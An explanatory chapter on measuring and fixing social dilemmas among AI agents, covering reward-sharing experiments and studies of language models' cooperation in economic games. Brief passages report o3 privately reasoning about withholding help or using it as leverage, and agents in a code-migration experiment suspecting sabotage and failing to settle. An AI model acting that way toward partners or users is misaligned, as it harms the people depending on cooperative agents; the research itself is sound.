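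The same algebra gives a shortcut for any group of interchangeable agents. If defecting gains an agent g and reduces the others' combined payoff by L, the agent does better by cooperating when s is below L ÷ [L + (n − 1)g]. On a Schelling diagram, g is the gap between the lines, and L is g plus the rise in total welfare when one more agent cooperates. In the four-player game, g is 0.5 and the total rises by 1, so L is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.5 again. If the gap varies, the threshold is the lowest result across the diagram. However, this shortcut compares only two fixed policies, and real agents may find others once their incentives change.

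### Estimating the level by training agents

Willis and colleagues (2025) deal with that problem by letting agents learn new policies as the sharing increases. Their procedure has two training stages and a statistical test.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the researchers add self-interested learners one at a time, as they did in the simulated orchard. The agents learn basic skills before they face competitors, and in a social dilemma they often also learn selfish habits. The researchers want those habits because they make the next stage a harder test.

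In the second stage, the researchers lower s step by step while the same agents keep learning. Each step sets the ratio between the weight an agent gives its own reward and the weight it gives each other agent's. The ratio falls from 20 to 1 down to 1 to 1, which for seven agents takes s from 0.77 to 0.14. Each step lasts 9,000 episodes, or 18 million moves in the simulated world, and the researchers repeat the process with five random seeds (different random starting points). If agents that have learned to be selfish start cooperating at some value of s, learning at that value probably settles only on cooperation.

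To decide when the group has fully recovered, the researchers find the value of s with the highest average group reward. They then use Dunnett's test, which compares several sets of results with a single control, to see which other values did significantly worse. The estimate is the largest s that did not do significantly worse. Since they test only certain values, the result is a range from that s to the next higher value tested.

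### Two dilemmas and a false alarm

The team applied the method to three worlds from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated environments for testing how groups of agents behave. In Commons Harvest, the orchard world, seven agents pick apples from six patches. In Clean Up, seven agents also earn a point per apple, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Growth stops entirely when pollution reaches 40%. The results near the threshold were:

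| s | Commons Harvest: average group reward (p-value) | Clean Up: average group reward (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (0.01) | 3,646 (about 0) |
| 0.29 | 540 (best) | 4,173 (0.06) |
| 0.25 | 510 (0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 524 (0.27) | 4,289 (0.20) |

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a shortfall from the best result. Willis and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as significantly worse. With that threshold, the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. A seven-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2 has a level of 0.29, so these worlds reward selfishness about as strongly as that simple game does.

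In Clean Up, sharing rewards changed how the agents divided the work. After pretraining, three agents would clean the river at the start of an episode and then leave to pick apples until the pollution returned. In a recording made after reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

The Commons Harvest estimate looks fairly solid, since the group reward nearly doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is much less certain. At s = 0.29 the average was about 10% below the best, with a p-value of 0.06. Under the more common 0.05 threshold, that shortfall would not be significant, and the range would move up to 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. With only five seeds per value, the data cannot reliably rank the two worlds.

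Using few seeds also tends to make a setting look milder than it is. The method accepts the largest s that is not significantly worse than the best, and noisy results make real shortfalls harder to detect. An auditor should therefore consider how large a shortfall is as well as whether it is statistically significant.

Even the best result in Commons Harvest fell short of the best possible, since the seven agents together collected less than a single agent could alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating. The estimate marks the point where more sharing stops helping these particular learners. Their starting habits also matter. When training began with agents that had only ever played alone, the groups learned to cooperate even with s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. So the estimate is a cautious target for agents that are already selfish,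 and agents without that history may need less sharing.

Externality Mushrooms, the third world, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looked like one. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. An orange mushroom destroys red ones. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one earns 0.4 points instead of 1, so its interests seem to conflict with the group's.

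Reward exchange did not help, and group reward fell slightly as the agents shared more. The Schelling diagram showed that welfare was highest with one defector, which breaks the first condition. It also showed that agents generally did better by choosing the cooperative policies, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms now benefits later, when the others eat the additional green ones.

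Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players never discovered this. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, and all of them earned little. Their behaviour did not serve even their own interests, though an observer would probably have called it selfish. Their learning algorithm could not connect an action with a reward that arrived many steps later through another agent's behaviour. Agents in a real system could make the same mistake, overloading a service because they never learned that waiting would get their own work done sooner. Before blaming incentives, an operator should give one agent a more patient policy and check whether it does better for itself. If it does, better training or information may solve the problem.

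The diagrams have a similar weakness, because they depend on which policies the researchers choose to call cooperative. In Clean Up, both "cooperators" and "defectors" cleaned the river, and the defectors typically just started later. At least two agents had to clean at once to reduce the pollution, so total welfare jumped when the second cooperator joined. In the version of Clean Up that Guo and colleagues built for language models, a single cooperative agent could maintain the public good among less cooperative models, though this lowered its own return. The number of cooperators a system needs can therefore change between versions, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

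### How other measures differ

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is the measure most similar to the self-interest level. They add a fraction α of the group's welfare to each player's payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. The scale is reversed, so a high selfishness level, like a low self-interest level, means that the players need a lot of encouragement. The extra payoff is not taken from any player, whereas reward exchange only moves existing rewards between players.

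The price of anarchy instead measures the damage selfishness can do, as the highest possible total welfare divided by the total welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, it is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Apt and Schäfer prove that the price of anarchy is independent of the selfishness level by constructing a game for every combination of a positive selfishness level and a price of anarchy above 1. A setting can therefore have a high price of anarchy and be easy to fix, or have a low one and strongly resist cooperation.

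The measures can rank the same games in different orders. In the table below, a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

| Game | Self-interest level (low is severe) | Selfishness level (high is severe) | Price of anarchy (high is costly) |
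|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| Public goods, 4 players, multiplier 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Public goods, 40 players, multiplier 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 |

Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) point out in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* that Stag Hunt is not a problem by the selfishness level. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the players only have to choose it. Stag Hunt is more severe than the Prisoner's Dilemma by the self-interest level, because that measure requires cooperation to be worthwhile even for a player whose partner defects. The selfishness level is enough for an operator whose agents can rely on one another, or on someone who announces the plan, but the self-interest level is a safer guide when the agents are strangers.

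The two public goods games swap places for a different reason. The 40-player game is much more severe by the self-interest level, s*, but milder by the selfishness level, α. For these games, either number can be calculated from the other and the number of players, n, using α = (1 − s*) ÷ (n·s* − 1). The self-interest level reflects how much of its reward an agent must pass on in total, while the selfishness level reflects how much weight it must put on the group's welfare. In a group of 40, even a small weight on everybody's welfare is a large total commitment, so comparing groups of different sizes without saying which of these matters would be a mistake.

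When choices come in degrees, such as how many requests to send, the selfishness level can be infinite. Apt and Schäfer show this for a simple commons in which each player's payoff is the amount it takes multiplied by the fraction of the resource left over. Two players maximize their combined payoff by taking a quarter of the resource each. If one takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024, while the combined payoff falls by only 0.0001. The smaller the extra amount, the larger the player's gain is relative to the group's loss, so no finite α entirely removes the temptation to take more. An operator would hardly notice such a small loss, so for systems like these it makes more sense to look for an outcome close to the best, as Willis and colleagues do when they accept any result that is not significantly worse.

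*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the price of anarchy to Markov games and counts a game as a social dilemma whenever it exceeds 1. This test is simple but too broad for diagnosing selfishness. If two robots both keep left when both keeping right would be faster, the price of anarchy is above 1, even though neither robot could gain by switching sides alone. The price of anarchy also changes if every payoff rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma reduces it from 3 to about 1.2, although the temptation to defect does not change. The other two measures stay the same.

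Roesch and colleagues have taken a first step towards defining a selfishness level for Markov games. For two players, they propose using the highest value found in any state where the players face a dilemma, so a single opportunity for serious exploitation determines the score. This caution may suit a security review, but the value is hard to compute. In experiments on versions of the apple-picking worlds, they set α by hand and found noticeably higher welfare at α = 100. At that setting, an agent weights its own reward and each other agent's in a ratio of 101 to 100, which is almost complete sharing. The result confirms that sharing helps but does not locate the threshold.

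### Unequal agents and what the total leaves out

The self-interest level makes every agent share with every other at the same rate, which can require more sharing than necessary when agents affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues (2023) describe a ring of players in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives 3 to the next player. With three players the self-interest level is 0.6, and by their formula it falls to about 0.05 with 64. If each player instead shares only with the one whose cooperation it depends on, all of them can keep 75% of their rewards, however long the ring is. The researchers call this figure, which allows unequal sharing, the general self-interest level. An operator of a pipeline, where each agent hands work to the next, would badly overestimate how strongly the setting rewards selfishness by using the simpler measure.

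For games small enough to write as a payoff table, a computer can find the general level. In tests, solving time roughly tripled with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players. The later work on simulated worlds leaves finding the general level to future research. All agents in its three worlds had the same abilities and random starting places, so its estimates offer little guidance for a market that mixes strong and weak agents.

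When agents are unequal, each needs its own pair of lines in the Schelling diagram. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom receives five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner betrays a loyal partner, he still serves five years, while the partner serves only three. Someone comparing their prison terms would mistake the betrayer for the victim. The paper instead places each agent's result on a scale from its own worst outcome to its best. This makes the agents' behaviour comparable, but it does not settle how much one agent's loss should count against another's gain.

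Adding up agents' rewards assumes that they are measured in a common unit. This is reasonable when all the agents collect apples, but there is no obvious exchange rate between an hour that one assistant saves its user and ten dollars that another earns for its user. The choice of welfare measure can also change whether a game is a social dilemma. If welfare means the payoff of the worst-off player, the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer qualifies (Willis et al., 2023). Starting from mutual defection, a player that cooperates alone drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the minimum payoff.

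The total also covers only the agents in the game. When sellers keep undercutting one another, a low self-interest level is good for their customers, but the total doesn't include what those customers save.

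## Predicting what the agents will do, singly and in large groups

A low self-interest level means that a setting rewards agents for being selfish, but it doesn't determine whether they will be. An analyst can use three methods to predict this before deployment, though each relies on an assumption that may not hold. The analyst can solve the game for its equilibria, simulate agents that learn or copy one another, or put the actual models in the situation and count their choices.

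| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solve for equilibrium | Agents know the payoffs, choose their best reply and expect others to do the same | The game has several equilibria, or agents care about something besides their payoff |
| Simulate learning or imitation | The analyst has guessed the rule by which behaviour changes | Agents change by some other rule, or not at all |
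| Test the models | Behaviour in the test carries over to real use | The wording, the partners or the model version changes |

### Equilibrium and simulation

The equilibrium prediction for the Traveler's Dilemma holds only if each player trusts the other to follow a chain of reasoning to its end. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both start from the lower price, and the player who named the higher one pays $2 to the other. Two players who name $5 get $5 each, but a player who drops to $4 gets $6 and leaves the other with $2. Once both expect $4, naming $3 is better, and the same reasoning takes them down to the predicted $2 each.

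Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points and had them play this game and three other social dilemmas once each. The recent models nearly always defected, as the equilibrium predicts.

Equilibrium analysis predicts behavior less accurately when nobody gives that instruction and the game repeats. In a ten-round game with an announced end, no one can punish a defection in round ten, so a self-interested player defects then. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Yet in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. If the players don't know when the game will end, lasting cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, so the analysis doesn't tell us which to expect.

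A simulation can show which of several equilibria a population drifts towards, as the orchard experiments did for reinforcement learners. But it can only work out the consequences of the rule its designer chose for how behaviour changes. A deployed language model does not usually retrain itself after poor results, but its user may rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. For assistants, a rule in which users copy one another is therefore probably more realistic than one in which agents learn by trial and error.

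### Does reasoning make a model more selfish?

Researchers who test the models directly have often asked whether thinking longer makes the models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length unless asked to. They gave it one round of the four-player public goods game, with 100 points per player and a multiplier of 2. In the prompt, they explained the rules and said that everything else, including good strategies and future interaction, was uncertain, but they did not give the model a goal.

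GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one five-step trial, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an aim that was not in the prompt.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with counterparts that reason before answering. Each model played each game 100 times.

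| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: times it cooperated | Public goods game: times it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3's cooperation rate was already low, and Claude's fell by only a few points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and may have changed other parts of its training. The experiment with written-out steps is better evidence that reasoning matters, because it kept the model the same.

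The single-model rates could not have predicted how groups that mixed GPT-4o with o1 would behave. Li and Shirado ran every combination of the two in groups of four, over ten rounds, without telling the models how long the game would last. Groups with two of each model contributed 57.5% of the time at first, the average of the two models' usual rates. Then GPT-4o contributed less as it saw others not contributing, o1 contributed somewhat more, and the group's rate settled below 50%.

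In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But the more copies of o1 a group had, the less everyone in it earned. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals are consistent with measuring how much the group gained over keeping all its points, which could be at most 4,000. A user comparing the two assistants within the same group would have picked o1, even though groups of only o1 earned the least.

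### The same model in other settings

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models in GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a shared resource and can talk to one another. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between agents was essential to success.

Those models are long out of date, so the survival rates are now mainly of historical interest, but one of GovSim's experiments is still a useful diagnostic. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with five copies of the same model in each run. It describes a sentence added to the prompt, which tells each agent that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The sentence gives the agents a forecast without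 changing their rewards. If a group preserves the stock with the sentence but empties it without the sentence, the agents probably lacked foresight more than goodwill.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a moral reason to cooperate would change models' choices. Nine models played repeated two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. The neutral prompt described only the game. In the other versions, defecting meant misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy or making a polluting cleaning product. None of the prompts set a goal.

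Every model cooperated more when the story gave it a moral reason to, but cooperation rates in the moral versions still ranged from 7.9% for Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All the models behaved worse when a low payoff could end the game early. Most behaved best with a business partner and worst with users' privacy, where the people harmed were outside the game.

The neutral results are harder to reconcile with those of Li and Shirado. GPT-4o cooperated in about 95% of their trials, but only 20% of the time in the neutral games of Backmann and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from nearly 100% to 34%. The two studies gave the models different partners. Backmann and colleagues used scripted opponents, half of which always defected, and the models could see the defection after the first round. An operator can therefore learn very little from a cooperation rate without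 a description of the partner.

Reasoning models were not consistently more or less cooperative than non-reasoning ones either. The two least cooperative models in the moral versions, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reason before answering. But o3-mini, which also reasons, cooperated 47% of the time, more than the non-reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash (30%) and DeepSeek-V3 (23%).

### Retests in 2026

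Later studies mostly count against the idea that more reasoning generally makes models more selfish. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first, and so did the other recent models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

This test could hardly have found an effect, though. The instruction to maximise their own points had already pushed nearly all the models to defect every time, so reasoning could not make them more selfish. Tewolde and colleagues also speculate that companies now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. If so, selfishness may have spread to models that answer without reasoning first.

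Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games with rules and a history of play, which left more room for differences to appear. Reasoning made almost no difference to how often models cooperated. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which thinks before answering, cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The company that made a model mattered more than the model's size or whether it reasoned. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time.

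The gap between companies should be interpreted with some care because the larger and smaller models faced different opponents. The nine largest played only scripted strategies, with one trial for each pairing and game, while the others also played one another. Different opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's result, though, since it cooperated only 2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, as it lists 54,560 for one of its two designs but only 51,906 in total.

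Two other studies had similar results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where players were told how similar they were to their counterparts, Gemini cooperated about as much at each of four levels of reasoning effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), helping others costs nothing, so there is no dilemma. OpenAI's o3 still wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, never did.

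The most recent retest, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also checks whether the models understand the game. It pairs the Prisoner's Dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player, so defecting is a sign of confusion. Unlike the older models, the newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they responded mainly to how their partner played and to its reputation.

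The original finding holds for several models from 2024 and early 2025, in single games with no stated goal, but an operator can't use it to predict how a new model will behave. The model's instructions, its partner's behaviour and who made it would be better guides.

Even knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to its behavior for long. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would therefore see defection rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double, though Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often. The practical warning still holds, and it means tests need to be repeated after every upgrade.

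### Strategies in words, then in code

Testing a model one decision at a time becomes expensive when hundreds of agents interact over many rounds. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues instead asked each model for a complete strategy in advance. The model first described the strategy in ordinary language, then turned the description into a short program in response to a second request. Separating these steps makes it less likely that poor coding will look like selfishness, and developers can read the strategy before they release an agent.

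The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each wrote 512 strategies per game under Selfish instructions and 512 under Collective ones, for a total of 9,216 across all models and games. The researchers used four words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish, or "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, so that the results would not depend on a single word.

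All the games lasted 20 rounds. Two were the public goods game with a multiplier of 2 and the fishery-like common pool. The third was a collective risk game, in which each player can keep 1 unit or give it up to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the players give, everyone receives 2 units, including those who kept theirs. The group does best when exactly half contribute, because any further contribution is wasted.

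A typical Selfish strategy by Claude for the public goods game defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes with some probability, but only if at least two others contributed in the previous round. This strategy is moderately cooperative against generous players, but four copies of it would never contribute, because each would wait for others to start.

### Fingerprints over 5,461 histories

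To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one on every possible history in their seven-round test. A player sees only how many of the other three cooperated in each round, a number from 0 to 3. There is therefore one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461 across all seven rounds. Because some programs choose at random, the researchers ran each program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated. These 5,461 rates are the program's behavioural fingerprint.

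The fingerprint covers situations that a few trial games might never produce, but its average can mislead because three-quarters of the histories come just before the last round, when Selfish strategies almost always defect. The 8% cooperation rate of Claude's Selfish strategies in the public goods game therefore mostly reflects how they play the last round. Gemini's Selfish strategies averaged only 14%, but they were much more likely than the others to contribute in the first round.

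That opening move mattered a lot when the strategies played one another. The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 strategies from a single model, varied the proportion of Selfish and Collective ones, and drew 200 random groups for each mixture. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini's Selfish strategies still did well because enough of them began by contributing and then responded to one another. The performance of Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%, and GPT's mostly Selfish groups came close to the worst possible result.

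Gemini's advantage did not carry over to the common pool. Its strategies preserved the stock in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective population reached only half of the possible welfare. Gemini failed worse than any other model in large groups, but a developer who had tested it only in small ones would have approved it.

### One step of imitation

Mixtures show what a given population would do, but users can change the population by copying whoever is doing well. In the simulation of 512 users by Willis and colleagues, each user has a model and an attitude. In every generation the users' assistants play at least four games in random groups. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that person's model and attitude. The probability that user i copies user j comes from the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula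 in physics:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the least and 1 the most that any single player could earn. The number β sets how strongly users respond to a difference in payoffs, and the main experiments use β = 1. If the payoffs are equal, p is one half.

In the public goods game with groups of 64, a contribution costs 1 and returns 2 ÷ 64, or 0.03, to the contributor. If we assume for simplicity that Collective assistants always contribute and Selfish ones never do, a Selfish user earns on average 0.97 more per round than a Collective user. Possible payoffs range from 0.03 for a lone contributor to 2.97 for a lone defector, so the difference of 0.97 becomes 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale.

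A Collective user who looks at a Selfish one therefore switches with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.33)), or 58%, while a Selfish user who looks at a Collective one switches with probability 42%. If the population starts with 256 of each, about 128 users of each type will look at a user of the other type. About 75 of those Collective users and 53 of those Selfish users will switch, so after one generation there will be roughly 22 more Selfish users than before.

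That is a small change, and users in this model often copy people who are doing worse than they are. But Selfish users keep their advantage, and after about 13 such generations, 90% of users would be Selfish. By then, a Selfish user's payoff would have fallen from about 2 per round to 1.2, and a Collective user's from about 1 to 0.2. Selfish users would still earn 0.97 more per round, so nobody would have a reason to switch back.

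The actual simulation is less mechanical, because most of the strategies respond to what others do. In each generation, a user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random, so no option disappears for good. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, for 2,000 generations each time.

### What happened to welfare

Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, which is 0% at the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% at the highest. They averaged it over the last 100 generations:

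| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The percentages mean different things in different games. In the public goods game, efficiency is the share of all possible contributions that players made. Players made only 4% of possible contributions while 11% of users still gave Collective instructions, so even the Collective assistants must have kept their money most of the time. They had presumably been willing to contribute but stopped when too few others did.

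The 23% efficiency in the collective risk game is a complete failure, since efficiency is 24% if all 64 players defect. Universal defection scores above zero because the lowest possible total comes when 31 players contribute and miss the threshold by one. In the common pool, each user could collect up to 42 units over 20 rounds. An efficiency of 91% corresponds to about 39 units each, and 15% to about 10.

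The researchers suggest that small groups do better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of Collective users, who then earn enough to attract imitators. When half the population is Collective, a Collective user's three partners are all Collective too one time in eight. With 63 partners, this practically never happens. Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 barely changed the results, so the advantage of small groups does not seem to depend on a few users being lucky in their partners.

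A contributor's own return also shrinks as the group grows, so the experiment does not separate the effect of group size from the effect of a lower return. It cannot rule out that a large group would do much better if contributors got back half of what they put in.

The results depend more on β, which sets how eagerly users copy success. In public goods groups of 64, efficiency fell from 19% with β at 0.25 to 1% with β at 4. Large groups did worse than small ones at every setting. In the public goods and collective risk games with groups of 64, most of the population came to use GPT-5.4 Mini with Selfish instructions, which would also expose many users to the same model's mistakes.

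### How far to trust the tests

Small changes in a prompt's wording seem to have little effect on cooperation. Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts three times each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the cooperation rates moved by only 1.8 percentage points on average. Changing what the prompt implies can have a larger effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cooperation fell when the prompt described how the players differed instead of what they had in common.

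Single words can also have unexpected effects. When Willis and colleagues asked for a "collective" strategy in the common pool game, all three models wrote programs that behaved more like the Selfish set than like the programs they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". An operator who wants restraint should check what strategies the chosen word produces.

The amount of history in the prompt can also affect how often an agent cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma choices when the prompt included one past round and in 25% when it included 80. Two Llama models and a Gemma model cooperated almost every time, regardless of history length. For some models, a ten-round test may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent with months of records will behave.

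Models' training data also includes writing about these games. The prompt in the study by Willis and colleagues names the "N-Player Public Goods Game". Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, as Piche and colleagues did in their training experiments, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs. The harmony game is a stronger check because it looks like the famous puzzle but has a different best answer. A model will change its behaviour in this game if it is using the payoffs, but may not if it is repeating a textbook answer.

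Most of the tests allow only two actions, while an assistant on a shared service can send any number of requests. In Backmann and colleagues' public goods game, players could contribute part of their money. When the researchers counted only full contributions as cooperative, GPT-4o's score dropped sharply, while DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. GPT-4o often gave only a little, which a two-action test would not have shown.

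The largest simulation also used small, cheap models at low reasoning effort, so its forecast may be too pessimistic for larger models. Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Haiku, and that GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano. But people who run very large numbers of assistants have good reason to choose cheap models.

It is less clear whether conduct in games carries over to real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested this, and its title suggests that conduct does carry over for teams doing scientific tasks. Members of such a team presumably want the same result, so the finding may not extend to agents with competing principals.

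A model's average cooperation rate can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in Affonso's games, more than any other model tested. But in Anthropic's code-migration experiment, where the agents had incompatible instructions, most of its runs either ended by force or never settled. In the games, Opus 4.6 had cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The agents in the migration experiment believed that someone was sabotaging them, so the 4.5% figure was probably the better guide to what they would do.

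## Changing the agents: social preferences, training with others and instructions

When tests suggest that agents will defect, a developer can try changing the agents before changing their environment. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward, so the most direct remedy is to include other agents' welfare in that reward. A developer can also train agents alongside others that are still learning or, if the agents are language models, change their instructions. Each method can produce agents that cooperate, but it is harder to produce agents that keep cooperating when a partner exploits them or when their owners would profit from a more selfish version.

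### Two ways to care about others

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum. If rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, the agent maximises

uᵢ = w × rᵢ + (1 − w) × r̄.

In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises each other player's by 0.5. This changes u by −0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 − w, so the agent contributes whenever w is below 0.5, whatever the others do. Reward exchange gave the same threshold, but there the agents passed actual rewards to one another. Here contributing still leaves the agent with a smaller payoff, and it counts as a gain only because of the agent's training.

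Inequity aversion is about comparison. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to describe people, and Hughes and colleagues gave it to reinforcement learners in 2018:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other n − 1 agents. The weight α sets how much an agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Suppose both weights are 0.8 and the other three agents contribute. If the agent contributes too, everyone gets 2 and u is 2. If it keeps its unit, it gets 2.5, which is 1 more than each of the others. Subtracting 0.8 for being ahead leaves u at 1.7, so the agent contributes.

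If none of the others contributes, the same agent does the opposite. Contributing would leave it with 0.5 while the others have 1.5 each, so u would be −0.3, against 1 for keeping. The table shows how much u changes when the agent contributes instead of keeping:

| Other players who contribute | Selfish agent | Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
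| 1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

In Schelling diagram terms, inequity aversion with these weights removes greed but increases fear. Universal contribution becomes an equilibrium, but so does universal defection, and the agent stops contributing if even one other player defects. The weighted-sum agent has the opposite weakness, because it keeps contributing alone while three others free-ride.

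In environments with many steps, a single reward reveals little about who is ahead, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The two weights also lead to different behaviour in these environments. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) explains that in Clean Up, an agent that dislikes being ahead does a share of the cleaning, while one that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire its beam at agents that take more.

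### Judging others by one's own experience

Both formulas need the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply them, but rival manufacturers have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues published a method that doesn't need the other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to what it sees another agent doing. This gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the other agent's place, which it uses in an ordinary social preference.

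A running total of past rewards makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. The researchers therefore added the agent's estimate of what it could still earn from the other's position. They tried putting the estimates either in the reward itself or only in the weight that each training update gives to an action. Inequity aversion worked well only in the reward, while plain benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome to the agent's own, generally did better in the update.

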